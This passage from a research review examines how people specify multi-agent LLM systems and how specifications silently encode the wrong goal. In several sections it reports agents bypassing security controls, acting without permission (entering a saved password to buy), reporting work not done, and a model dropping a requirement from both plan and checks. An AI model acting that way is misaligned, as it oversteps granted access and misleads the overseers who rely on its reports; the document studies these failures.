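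Sometimes people have not yet decided what to ask for. Before building AgentBuilder, Liang and colleagues interviewed 12 people at the same company, half of whom had relevant technical or design experience. The interviewees listed many decisions that somebody has to make, such as whether an agent may make payments, delete photos or share documents, what it may know about its user, and when it should ask for permission. One interviewee said of asking for permission that "everybody wants something different".

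The 14 people who later built agents often disagreed with their own earlier choices. A software engineer designed an agent that asked for a lot of input, because they liked to know exactly what it would do, but then found answering it too much work. An engineering programme manager had the agent display everything it could about each action, and got "way too much text" when they ran it. A longer questionnaire at the start would not have helped either of them much, because they formed their preferences by seeing a version that didn't suit them.

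### Understanding what was built

People generally like to see a workflow as a list of steps. Participants in the AIAP study said the step-by-step display made the process easy to follow, and they took the software's restatement of their request as a sign that it had understood them. An and colleagues treat this as evidence that the restatement works. A stronger test would have been to show participants a restatement with a mistake in it and count how many objected. In the first-stage usability survey, the item about confidence scored 62 out of 100, while the one about consistency scored 80. One participant was still unsure whether AIAP would do the tasks properly because there was no code.

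The robot study offers better evidence that readable steps help. Six of Stegner and colleagues' participants wanted to redo their program after reading the steps Tabula generated, and one said the output was obviously wrong and that they knew exactly why. But a robot carrying groceries from a garage to a kitchen is easier to picture than a policy agent following a paragraph on how to set a refund, because the paragraph's author has to imagine the cases the agent will meet.

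Plain language may also help less as a workflow grows. *AgentSPEX* (2026) presents a format for writing much of a workflow as ordinary text. Its developers showed 23 people equivalent workflows in AgentSPEX and LangGraph, a framework for programmers, and asked for their opinions in an online form. Participants generally found the AgentSPEX version more readable, and some called it "accessible to non-coders", but most preferred LangGraph for complex workflows with many steps. They gave these opinions after only reading the workflows, and nobody checked whether they had understood either version correctly.

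People without training can also have trouble reading diagrams. *From Review to Reuse* describes a tool that shows people a workflow after an agent has finished a task. Participants with no background in workflow automation first had to learn how to read the representation, even though they were experienced users of AI agents. The study was too short to show whether the difficulty fades with practice.

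More technical detail does not always help. AgentBuilder has a debugging mode that shows the agent's stated reasoning, the text it received and an "accessibility tree", a structured text version of the web page. Six of the 14 participants found the more detailed material hard to interpret. Three of those six were software or machine-learning engineers who said they had extensive experience writing prompts. The programme manager mistook the accessibility tree for the agent's reasoning and misdescribed what the agent had done.

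### Judging whether it works

Liang and colleagues' participants watched their agents closely and still missed mistakes. One, a software engineer, had chosen not to display the agent's actions and did not realise that it had put four croissants in the cart. When the same person asked for a large latte, the agent added a medium one, although its stated reasoning referred to a large one. Seven of the 14 lost track of whether the agent was running, had hit an error, had stopped, or was waiting for an answer. They had to follow a web page and a chat panel at once, and some paused the agent to catch up. They asked for clearer signs of what the agent was doing and ways to test how it would behave in different situations.

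Here, a single agent ordered coffee while its author watched. The refund team would start at nine every morning, whether or not the owner was at a screen.

AIAP's second stage suggests people sense the problem. On a questionnaire scored from -3 to +3, the ten participants gave AIAP 2.1 for efficiency but only 0.9 for dependability, its lowest score. One complained that nearly identical inputs gave slightly different outputs. Another found it awkward to build logic out of a language model at all.

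The AIAP paper's abstract says that the platform's features "significantly improved" participants' ability to develop services, but the paper reports no comparison with another tool or an ordinary chatbot. One participant thought the paper-summarising task was simple enough for ChatGPT. None of the questionnaires measured whether a workflow did what the participant intended. Six of the eight authors work for Enhans, the company behind AIAP, so the benefits need an outside test, though the complaints they collected are still worth considering.

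Users can also rate an agent highly without recognising its failures. In Shome and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and many participants did not realise anything had gone wrong. One blamed their own ignorance of the product. Yet Operator averaged 88.8 out of 100 for holiday planning on the System Usability Scale, far above the usual score. Shome and colleagues consider both the praise and the problems genuine, and note that the agents were new to all the participants.

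Experience helps only to a degree. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people who regularly delegate work to agents, nearly half of them in software engineering. Each read scenarios for five of the 23 kinds of failure found in the Reddit posts. The kinds they judged most serious tended to be the ones they expected to be hardest to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and noticeability was -0.61). These included agents bypassing security controls, taking consequential actions without asking, and reporting work they had not done. The survey measured opinions and did not test whether people notice these failures, but it suggests that watching agents work may not be a reliable way to catch serious errors.

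People also struggle to recall failures without examples. Before they saw any scenarios, participants had to describe a time when an agent failed them. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of delegation, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. After participants read concrete examples, it emerged that each kind had happened to at least one of them. Even experienced authors will therefore probably give a short list if an editor prompts them with "What could go wrong?" Showing them a few plausible failures and asking which ones matter should work better.

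### From using agents to defining them

Shome and colleagues group their findings into five barriers. Their participants delegated one job and saw its result, whereas an author writes instructions for many later runs, often for other people. The last column of the table is therefore an inference about authors, not a finding of the study.

| Barrier | What happened to people using agents | What it probably means for authors |
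|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations of the agent | They misjudged its abilities and their own role | A wrong assumption affects every run |
| Trust taken for granted | Agents asked for account access and acted without checking preferences | The author grants access that may affect customers or colleagues |
| Different ways of working together | Some wanted to pause the agent or make small corrections | The author has to decide in advance when a person can step in |
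| Too much communication | Logs buried the important events, and preferences were hard to put into words | Writing the description is just as hard, while logs matter mainly in testing and repair |
| Poor self-assessment by agents | Agents froze or repeated themselves without reporting a problem | Nobody may be watching when it happens |

Wrong expectations and poor self-assessment carry over most directly. Trust changes more, because the person building the agent now sets its limits. In a small example from AgentBuilder, an agent entered a saved password to make a purchase without asking. The technical project manager who built the agent was uncomfortable with this but learned of it only by running it.

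Newer products may well have fixed some of the faults, such as Operator's silent freezes. Shome and colleagues argue that people will still need to delegate, oversee, intervene and recover however capable the models become. That seems especially true for people who build multi-agent systems. Even if a stronger model asked the shop owner what "late" means, the owner would still have to check whether the agents follow the answer.

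### What several agents add

Someone building a team of agents also has to decide which agent does what. For *FlowForge*, Hao, Kang and colleagues (2025) interviewed four AI researchers. Each had led at least one major multi-agent project, and one was a co-author of the paper. All four emphasised how many decisions such a system involves. The designer has to split the task, choose between one agent and several for each part, decide how the agents communicate, and configure each of them. Even these specialists relied heavily on intuition, past examples and analogies with how people solve problems.

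Once they had one version running, they also tended to make small changes to it and rarely tried a different structure. They noticed some drawbacks, such as the running cost, only after they had built the system, when they were reluctant to start again.

Hao and colleagues then compared their tool, FlowForge, with LangGraph Studio, a visual editor for LangGraph, the framework that AgentSPEX's readers had judged. Nine people who already knew about multi-agent workflows used both tools to create a system that writes scripts for 25-second videos about research papers. In LangGraph Studio, they took 18 minutes on average to get a first workflow running, and two had not managed it when their 25 minutes ran out. They typically made one or two steps in a row and gave every step to a single agent. To improve the results, they rewrote the prompts without changing the structure.

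FlowForge suggests several ways to divide a task and several ways for agents to cooperate, such as having one review another's work. The same people needed about ten minutes with it, and eight of the nine tried different divisions of the task. Much of that variety came from the tool itself, and more variety does not necessarily mean better workflows. In a separate example, a user built workflows to tell stories from film data, and neither more steps nor more agents consistently improved the results. Still, the comparison shows how readily people mistake a structural problem for a wording problem.

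Suppose a customer writes to the refund team to say that they no longer mind the delay. The intake agent passes on the order details but not the message, and the policy agent sets a refund. The owner sees an unnecessary refund, blames the policy agent because it made the decision, and adds a sentence to its prompt about respecting customers' wishes. This cannot work, because the policy agent never receives the message. To find the fault, the owner would have to suspect the hand-off rather than the decision, and look at what passed between the agents.

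Even developers struggle to make sense of long conversations between agents, according to research by Epperson and colleagues that Liang and colleagues cite. AgentBuilder's participants had trouble following just one agent across two panels. A team of agents adds messages that aren't addressed to the person building it, and an early misunderstanding may show up only several messages later, in a different agent's work.

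None of these studies observed people without training dividing a job among several agents. An and colleagues argue that such people should not have to, because reasoning about roles and dependencies could overwhelm them, and recommend presenting the team as a single agent. Their participants found AIAP coherent. But the work is still divided, and when neither of two agents takes on a responsibility, an author who sees only one agent has little chance of finding out why it was missed.

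## How can a specification look right and still encode the wrong goal?

A specification contains a silent semantic error if the agents do something unintended in just one situation that matters to the author, even a rare one. A team of refund agents could work well for months until a customer has three late items at once, although the error was there from the first day.

### Goals that an agent can meet in the wrong way

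Research on automated planning exactly defines a closely related fault, the misaligned goal. *Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) introduced the definition, and *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) applies it to language models. Both papers treat a goal as a set of facts that should be true when the agent has finished. The stated goal contains the facts the person asked for, and the true goal contains all the facts the person wants. The stated goal is misaligned if the agent could make every stated fact true but leave at least one wanted fact false.

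In Sikes and Sreedharan's example, a customer asks a bank's chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot picks the shortest plan and pays at once from the checking account, emptying it and triggering overdraft fees.

```
Stated goal:  the rent is paid
True goal:    the rent is paid
              + by credit card
              + at the end of the month
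Action:       pay now from the checking account
Result:       the rent is paid
              + from the checking account
              + today
```

The result contains the only fact in the stated goal but lacks two facts in the true goal, so the chatbot has done what it was told without giving the customer what they wanted.

Whether a goal is misaligned depends on the agent as well as the wording. If the chatbot could only schedule credit-card payments for the end of the month, "pay my rent" would be a good instruction, because no available action could go wrong. Connecting an agent to a new tool, such as a second bank account, can therefore make a sound instruction misaligned even if its wording stays the same. Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that people choose their words to suit what they believe the agent can do, and that these beliefs are often mistaken.

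The definition is very broad, because one possible bad sequence of actions is enough to make a request misaligned. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a household robot that is asked for a cup of tea and uses poor leaves because they are closest. The person could have mentioned the quality of the leaves, but they would never think to mention that tea needs water, because they cannot imagine making it any other way. If the robot can make tea with something else, the request is misaligned, and so is almost every incomplete instruction that people give each other. The practical question is whether the system would choose a bad sequence.

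That depends on how the system makes its choices. A classical planner usually looks for the plan that is shortest or uses the fewest resources, so it will take any shortcut the goal leaves open. A language model leans towards what people usually do, so it would almost certainly use water. It is more likely to go wrong where the author wants something unusual or where there is no usual answer. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used configurations of coding agents on 69 families of system-maintenance tasks, varying how vague the instructions were. The agents overstepped what the instructions authorised. They acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction left the target unclear, and signs that a mistake could do widespread damage had only a weak effect on their behaviour.

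The definition also leaves out a kind of fault that an author would care about. If the refund team asked for approval of every refund, however small, it would never pay out more than $200 without permission, but the owner would have to answer a message about each one. Under the definition, this would be misaligned only if the true goal included "don't bother me with small refunds."

### A sentence with two meanings

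Some sentences are ambiguous before any software has touched them. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, present 1,100 requirements for multi-agent systems, which two experts wrote by hand and translated into ATL or a more expressive version of it. They deliberately included five kinds of awkward grammar. In four of them, there is one right reading and the software has to recover it. For example, one requirement is about a drone that can guarantee its eventual return to base, and it ends with the words "and the rover can too". The software has to work out what the rover can do. The fifth kind has more than one legitimate reading, as in this sentence:

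> Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area.

With three rovers, Aruta and colleagues give two translations:

```
Each rover alone:
  ⟨⟨Rover1⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_1
∧ ⟨⟨Rover2⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_2
∧ ⟨⟨Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area_3

All three together:
  ⟨⟨Rover1, Rover2, Rover3⟩⟩ G ¬in_hazardous_area
```

The double angle brackets name the agents that must bring something about. ⟨⟨Rover1⟩⟩ means "Rover 1 has a strategy to ensure, whatever the others do, that". G means "at every moment", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The first line therefore means "Rover 1 has a strategy to ensure, whatever the others do, that it is never in a hazardous area", and the next two lines repeat this for Rovers 2 and 3. The last formula means "Rovers 1, 2 and 3 have a joint strategy to ensure, whatever anyone else does, that no rover is ever in a hazardous area".

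Suppose Rover 1 is on a narrow ledge that ends at a crater, with Rover 2 right behind it and Rover 3 far away on safe ground. Rover 1 cannot get out of the way, so if Rover 2 drives forward, it will push Rover 1 over the edge. The three rovers can stay safe together by agreeing not to move, so the joint formula holds. But Rover 1 cannot guarantee its own safety if Rover 2 may do anything, so the other formula fails.

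The reverse cannot happen, because if each rover has a strategy that keeps it safe whatever the others do, the three can follow their strategies at the same time and all stay safe. Separate guarantees are therefore stricter, which makes one mistranslation worse than the other. Suppose the author wants separate guarantees because the rovers may lose radio contact, but the tool generates the joint formula. A model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds in a model of a system, would report that the requirement is met, even with Rover 1 on the ledge. The opposite mistake would produce a false alarm, which would at least prompt someone to look. Aruta and colleagues require a translator to return both formulas for such a sentence, but the language models they tested often returned only one or merged the two.

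The sentence has more possible readings than the two formulas distinguish. Aruta and colleagues note in an appendix that "a hazardous area" could refer to one particular area that every rover can avoid, or to a possibly different area for each rover. On either reading, a rover could avoid one crater and drive into another, which few people would intend. The formulas represent the area only by the label "in_hazardous_area", so somebody still has to decide what makes that label true.

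Office instructions can have the same structure. "Every agent must be able to stop a suspicious refund" could mean that the intake, policy and payment agents can each stop it alone, or that they can stop it only by acting together. A shop owner would probably want the first, since only one of them might notice the problem.

### What authors leave out and builders put in

People omit conditions even when they have the full instruction in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which hired annotators had to convey complete instructions through a chat window. They passed on everything only 34% of the time. An author who starts with a half-formed idea will probably leave out more.

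Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models make up for such omissions. They drew up 60 plausible requirements in total for giving travel advice, writing product descriptions and explaining code, then wrote prompts that stated some and omitted others. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format but 22.9% for conditional ones, such as giving weather warnings when a trip calls for them. Many business rules are also conditional, such as refunding late orders unless the shop has already sent a replacement, so models may often miss them when the prompt leaves them out.

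Yang and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are presumably better at guessing unstated requirements. But a model that guesses correctly may stop doing so after an update, because nothing in the prompt asks for the behaviour. When the researchers switched to a later version of the same model, performance was almost twice as likely to drop by more than 20% on omitted requirements as on stated ones. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that were easy to skim. A provider's update can therefore introduce an unnoticed error into a specification that nobody has edited. Stating every requirement doesn't fully solve the problem, because performance fell by up to 19% as the prompts grew longer.

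A specification can also contain a value that its author never gave. *LLMAP* (Yuan, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a route planner whose sample user wants to visit a museum, a park and a restaurant, "take my time", and be back at the hotel by 7 PM. A language model converts the request into settings for a route-finding program. The user states the deadline, but the program also needs numerical weights for the quality of the places and the distance between them, so the model has to turn "take my time" into numbers. In the paper's test data, the two weights add up to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1. A quality weight of 0.9 might send the user across town for a better restaurant, while 0.6 might favour a decent one nearby. Either seems compatible with taking one's time. The program then finds the best route for whichever weights it receives, so the plan will look well reasoned in both cases.

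In principle, invented values are easier to catch than omitted conditions. The refund specification contains the line "every day at 9:00", which the owner can see and question. It contains no line about replacements, so the owner would have to think of them unprompted.

Words can also change meaning when they are put into a specification. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) discusses a programming task that asks for the "maximum value" in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the tests supplied with the task show that its author wanted the largest whole number. The programs run without errors and give the right answer for any list without decimals. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether coding agents ask for clarification, deliberately creates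 this kind of problem by replacing precise words with vague ones such as "organize". In a shop, "refund" could mean money or store credit, and "customer" could mean the person who paid or the person who was waiting for the parcel.

Mistakes like these can far outnumber errors of form. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) examined 578 failures of a system that turns questions about data into interactive tools. In 520 of them (90%), the specification compiled and produced a plausible tool but misrepresented the question, for instance by using the wrong part of the data or optimizing the wrong quantity.

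### A repair that changed the job

When a check fails, many builders ask the model to repair the specification, and the repair can change its meaning. *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mission with two trucks and a robot arm. The trucks should drive to their destinations in parallel, arrive within 20 seconds and stay at least a metre apart, and then the arm should unload them. A language model writes a plan, along with constraints in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens and when. One program checks the plan against the constraints. Another looks for movements that would carry out the plan, and reports what went wrong if it finds none.

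Both programs caught mistakes in this example. The model's first plan started the unloading at the same time as the driving, which contradicted a constraint that truck 1 must arrive before the arm unloads it. After the model corrected this, the second program found that the trucks' direct routes crossed and that both trucks would reach the crossing at the same time. The model tried a detour, but truck 2 would have needed to drive about 37 metres at one metre per second, which is too far to meet the deadline. Its next attempt gave each truck a 20-metre route and kept the trucks about seven metres apart.

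In other runs, the model responded to the collision report by making the trucks take turns, which also prevents the collision. The program found safe movements and reported success, and nothing warned the user that the model had dropped "in parallel" from the mission. Dai and colleagues counted such runs as failures because they compared the results with the original request.

The checks could not detect the change because they had nothing to compare it with. The constraints that Dai and colleagues show for this mission cover the order of events, the arrival times and the distance between the trucks. The words "in parallel" affected only the structure of the plan, which the model was rewriting. The 20-second limit could have exposed the change indirectly, because two direct trips one after the other take about 28 seconds. The new plan could pass only if the constraints omitted that limit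 or applied it to each truck's journey separately. Since the model also writes the constraints, it can drop a requirement from both the plan and the checks.

The same kind of error occurred beyond the truck example. In 140 runs of the full system with GPT-5, across seven scenes, the program found workable movements 128 times, and 123 of those results did what the mission asked. The other five, from household and rescue missions, were wrong even though they had passed every automatic check.

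A similar repair in the refund team could cost money. Suppose the payment service rejects a $300 refund because it exceeds a limit on single transactions. The builder might fix this by splitting the refund into two payments of $150. That would clear the error, but if the $200 check applied to each payment separately, no one would be asked to approve the refund.

### Two faults in the refund team

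The refund specification may already contain this kind of fault. The owner wrote "check with me if it is over $200", and the builder took "it" to mean the refund for each item. The owner may have meant the total refunded to one customer. If so, a customer with three late items at $90 each would receive $270 without anyone asking the owner. In the definition's terms, the payments would satisfy the stated goal, because every individual refund over $200 has the owner's approval, but not the true goal.

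The line "otherwise: -> payment agent" could cause a second fault. Its indentation shows that it covers refunds of $200 or less. But a model that reads these lines as prose might apply "otherwise" to the owner's reply, so that anything except a refusal leads to payment. The platform might also stop waiting after a day and go on to the next step. Either way, the system would treat no reply as approval, and could pay a $250 refund while the owner was on holiday.

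| Test case | What the owner wants | What a specification with both faults does |
|---|---|---|
| One late item, $40 | Pay | Pays |
| One late item, $250, owner agrees | Ask, then pay | Asks, then pays |
| One late item, $250, owner refuses | Ask, then stop | Asks, then stops |
| Three late items for one customer, $90 each | Ask about the total | Pays $270 without asking |
| One late item, $250, owner does not answer | Ask and keep waiting | Asks, then pays |

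The faulty specification passes the first three tests, which are the ones most people would think of. The owner would find the first fault only by testing a customer with several late items, and the second only by ignoring a message from their own agents, which is an odd thing to do while testing them.

### What agreement among agents proves

Each additional agent can misinterpret the instructions. If three agents each interpret an instruction correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all three will be correct about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). With ten agents, this falls to about 60%.

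Agents that share a model are unlikely to make independent mistakes, since a phrase that misleads one copy will often mislead the others. Whether this helps or hurts depends on how the team is organised. It helps in a chain where a single misreading spoils the result. If each of three agents misreads 5% of instructions, the chain works 95% of the time when they always misread the same ones, compared with 86% when their mistakes are independent. It hurts when the agents are supposed to check each other, so that a misreading gets through only if all three make it. That would happen once in 20 instructions with fully shared mistakes, compared with once in 8,000 with independent ones.

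Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, prove a general version of this result and measure how much models share their mistakes. In one comparison, three copies of a model each inferred something about the same teammate, such as which convention the teammate was following in the cooperative card game Hanabi. An individual copy was wrong 32% of the time with GPT-5.4-mini and 11% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5. All three copies were wrong together 16% of the time with the weaker model and 9% with the stronger one, compared with the 3.4% and 0.15% expected if their mistakes were independent. When one copy of the stronger model was wrong, the other two were wrong too in about four cases out of five. The exact figures may not carry over to interpreting instructions, which is a different task from interpreting a teammate, but using a better model evidently does not make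 its copies good checks on each other.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models of average accuracy both got a question wrong on the HELM benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points, and the rate was higher for more accurate models.

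Asking one model several times has a similar weakness. Some tools generate several programs from the same description and treat any difference in their behaviour as a sign that the description is ambiguous. Richter and Papadakis tested the assumption behind this with three models. They sampled programs one at a time, ran them on the same inputs, and stopped as soon as two behaved differently. On more than 10% of the tasks in MBPP, a set of beginner programming problems, all the programs behaved alike and all were wrong. When the descriptions were made deliberately vague, incomplete or contradictory, the share could rise above 50%. By the formula Richter and Papadakis use, 29 matching programs in a row justify 95% confidence that the next one has at most a 10% chance of differing. But the formula only predicts whether the model will keep producing programs that behave alike, and the model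 may be misreading the description the same way each time.

*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Comparing agents can show how their biases differ, but it cannot reveal a bias they all share. Finding a shared bias requires either a judgment from outside the group or assumptions about the agents. If all three refund agents apply the $200 limit to each item, their agreement gives the owner no reason to think that this reading is correct.

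### Faults of specification, coordination and checking

A team can also fail when its specification is right. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studies more than 200 traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorts the failures into a taxonomy called MAST, which has 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The last column of the table applies these categories to the refund team.

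| Category | Share of failures | Examples | How it might look in the refund team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 42% | Not following the task's requirements, repeating steps, not recognising that the task is finished | The $200 limit applies to each item instead of each customer |
| Coordination between agents | 37% | Guessing instead of asking, drifting off the task, withholding information | The intake agent does not pass on a customer's message |
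| Checking | 21% | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | A reviewing agent confirms that a refund has an amount, but not that the amount is right |

The 42% of failures that MAST puts under specification includes more than misunderstood goals. Repeated steps account for 17 percentage points of it, and an author would often notice those. Of the 14 kinds of failure, the two closest to errors of meaning are failing to follow the task's requirements (11%), which MAST puts under specification, and acting on a wrong assumption instead of asking (12%), which it puts under coordination. In a later dataset of 1,642 traces, the first category is called "system design issues", according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and that name fits the contents better. The original study used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, so the shares may well be different now.

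An example from Cemri and colleagues shows why it matters where a fault comes from. They asked ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company with a team of agents, for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word. It wrote a game that used a short, fixed list of words. The problem may have been an unstated condition, since the request did not rule out a fixed list. They then asked again, explicitly ruling one out and requiring a new random word each day, but ChatDev still used a fixed list and introduced new errors. Because clearer wording did not fix the problem, Cemri and colleagues attribute this second failure to the design of the team. When they improved the descriptions of the agents' roles, without changing the model or the user's request, ChatDev's success rate rose by 9.4%.

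Newer work divides coordination faults into narrower categories. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of fault in hand-offs between agents, including missing data and "referential drift", which would cover a case where "the customer" means the buyer to one agent and the recipient to the next. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that cannot see each other's records. Its taxonomy includes "scope distortion", in which the job changes as one agent delegates it to another. The paper treats this as a more specific form of MAST's failure to follow the task's requirements. An author who reads only the original specification would miss this fault, because the job changes later, during delegation.

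An agent that checks the others' work can catch some of these faults, but only if it checks the right thing. ChatDev's reviewing agents approved a chess program that accepted illegal moves, because they checked things like whether the code compiled and not whether it followed the rules of chess. When Cemri and colleagues added a check against the overall aim of the task, the success rate rose by 15.6 percentage points. Anyone can look up the rules of chess, but the shop owner's wishes are written down only in one short sentence. If a reviewing agent compares the payments with the generated specification, it will approve three refunds of $90, because they follow the specification exactly. If it compares them with the owner's sentence instead, it will have to guess again what the word "it" refers to.

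## How often does translation get the meaning wrong?

In researchers' tests, leading language models correctly turned plain language into formal specifications about 25% to 96% of the time, depending on the task, the model and how the researchers judged the answers. The share of well-formed answers is usually higher, sometimes much higher, so it is a poor guide to accuracy.

For an author who cannot read the specification, the most useful figure is the share of accepted specifications that are wrong:

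```
                      accepted but wrong
silent error rate  =  ------------------
                         all accepted
```

This section looks at how often translation produces a specification that the software accepts but that has the wrong meaning. It leaves out specifications that the software rejects, because the author of a rejected specification finds out at once. Few researchers report this rate, but some publish enough numbers to calculate it.

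### Planning problems in 2024

The widest gap between form and meaning comes from automated planning. The usual format for planning problems is PDDL, the planning domain definition language. A domain file sets out the possible actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) had models write problem files from descriptions of problems that involved stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles.

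GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, wrote a readable file 96.1% of the time, and 94.4% of its files described a problem that a planner could solve. Only 24.8% described the right problem, so about three-quarters of the readable files were wrong. The best score, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open model, after training on the benchmark's own examples. An invented example shows how a goal can be solvable and still wrong:

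```
Request:  Build one tower, with b1 on b2 and b2 on b3.

Right:    (and (on b1 b2) (on b2 b3))
Wrong:    (and (on b1 b2))
```

A planner can meet the second goal by putting b1 on b2 while b2 stays on the table. It will report success, although b3 is not in the tower.

Comparing the text of two files would be unfair, because people can write the same goal in several ways. If there are only two blocks, "b1 is on b2" implies that b2 is on the table and that nothing is on b1, so a file may state those facts or leave them out. Zuo and colleagues therefore wrote a program that adds every fact the goal implies, turns each file into a network of objects and facts, and checks whether the two networks match. They proved that the program accepts a file only if it describes the same problem as the reference file.

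The check is strict about details that have little to do with the request. Many of the rejected files assigned types to the objects, although the domain file did not use types. Accuracy rose considerably when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake, which they think came from the models recalling other versions of these well-known problems. GPT-4o therefore misunderstood fewer requests than the 24.8% suggests.

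Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Their main evidence on PDDL is still the range from 24.8% to 34.2%, which describes two models from 2024. They rate the certainty of that range as "Very Low" because it rests on one benchmark with narrow tasks. They are more confident that leading models write well-formed temporal logic formulas over 90% of the time, but they found no study with an error rate for meaning below 10% on open-ended tasks. Whatever the exact rate, their main warning is that a program that checks a plan against a wrong specification can approve an unsafe plan, and that the approval makes people overconfident.

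### Goals written by people new to planning

Later models did much better on an easier version of the task. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on 90 goals, many of them for testing video games. The models translated between 92% (GPT-4.1) and 96% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) of the goals correctly, and only one of the 540 answers had invalid syntax. Employees of the researchers' company wrote the goals, and those who had never used PDDL wrote more than half of them.

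Better models probably explain part of the improvement, but the two tests also differed. Balyo and colleagues gave the models the domain file and a list of objects and asked only for the goal, whereas GPT-4o, in the other test, also had to describe the starting situation. Balyo and colleagues also had an expert review any answer that differed from the reference, who could accept an unusual but correct one.

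Half of the 90 goals were impossible to express in the domain, and the right answer was to say so. One tester wanted to "harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay", but the domain could not express the time limit. A model that dropped the limit would still produce a valid goal, but the planner might take an hour to reach it. Each of the six models returned a goal for two to four of the 45 impossible requests.

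Balyo and colleagues do not list wrong translations of the other 45 goals separately, but their totals allow for up to two per model. Each model therefore made three to five silent errors, which is at least half of its mistakes and about 7% to 11% of the goals it returned. Most of the remaining mistakes were refusals to translate a goal that the domain could express, which a user would notice.

The silent error rate depends heavily on what people ask for. If every request had been possible, each model would have made no more than two silent errors in 45. Real authors will make a mix of possible and impossible requests, and those who don't know what their tools can do, like many of the people in Shome and colleagues' study, will probably make more impossible ones.

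The prompt also affects how often models get the meaning wrong. With an earlier version of their prompt, Balyo and colleagues found that models often invented goals for impossible requests. They reduced the problem by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible and telling the model to explain itself in such cases. A builder that always returns a draft doesn't let its model report that a request is impossible.

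Even an expert may have to make a judgment call about whether a translation is correct. Balyo and colleagues class "Collect 40000 resources as fast as possible" as a goal that PDDL can express. The goal part of the file can state the amount but has no natural place for "as fast as possible". A tester who cared mainly about speed might call the translation wrong.

### Requirements for several agents

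ATL is more relevant to multi-agent systems because its formulas state what particular agents can guarantee. Aruta and colleagues, who wrote the rover example, set aside 218 of their 1,100 requirements for testing. GPT-5.4 translated 69.4% of them correctly with instructions alone and 85.6% with seven worked examples added. Four small open models translated 15% to 30% correctly with instructions alone and 35% to 46% with examples. After training on 765 of the other requirements, they reached 77% to 84% with examples, and the best was Qwen-Coder 7B at 84.4%.

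With 218 test items, chance could move a score by about six percentage points, so GPT-5.4 and the best small model were effectively level. This is useful for organisations that want to keep their requirements on their own computers. But the same two experts wrote the training and test sentences, and a model that has learned their habits may do worse on sentences written by office workers. Every model also answered only once, without step-by-step reasoning or a chance to correct itself, so a finished product could do better.

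Exact matching would have marked some correct translations as wrong. If an expert names a fact "discharged" and the model names it "patient_discharged", the two formulas mean the same thing but do not match. For GPT-5.4 without examples, exact matching would have cut the score from 69.4% to 21.3%. The trained models would have lost less because they had picked up more of the experts' wording, so exact matching would have rewarded them partly for their choice of names.

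To avoid this, Aruta and colleagues had an LLM judge assess every formula that did not match. They used Llama-3.3-70B for the main results because, of six candidates, its verdicts were closest to those of human experts. When they instead averaged all six judges' verdicts on the same formulas, GPT-5.4's score with examples fell from 85.6% to 68.1% and Qwen-Coder's from 84.4% to 73.1%.

Sentences with two legitimate readings were the hardest. The test set had 31 of them, and a model had to return both readings to be right. GPT-5.4 did so for 68% of them, Qwen-Coder for 63% and the weakest trained model for 27%. On the other 187 sentences, which have only one right reading, all the trained models and both GPT models with examples scored between 85% and 88%. These percentages imply that GPT-5.4 still made most of its errors on sentences with one right reading, about 22 compared with about 10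 on those with two.

Aruta and colleagues give no separate rates for the other kinds of awkward grammar, but they describe the typical mistakes. When a sentence ended with a phrase like "and the rover can too", a model might fail to identify what the second agent could do. When the agents' name came outside the main clause, as in "They can eventually ensure the game ends, the players", a model sometimes assigned the ability to the wrong agents.

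Before training, the small models mostly made errors of form, such as borrowing symbols from other logics. A model checker would reject those formulas, so with a score of 15%, fewer than 85% of the formulas were silently wrong. Training removed most of the errors of form, so a larger share of the remaining errors were in meaning. Aruta and colleagues do not publish the share of malformed formulas, so the silent error rate is unknown.

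### Specifications that copy the program's mistakes

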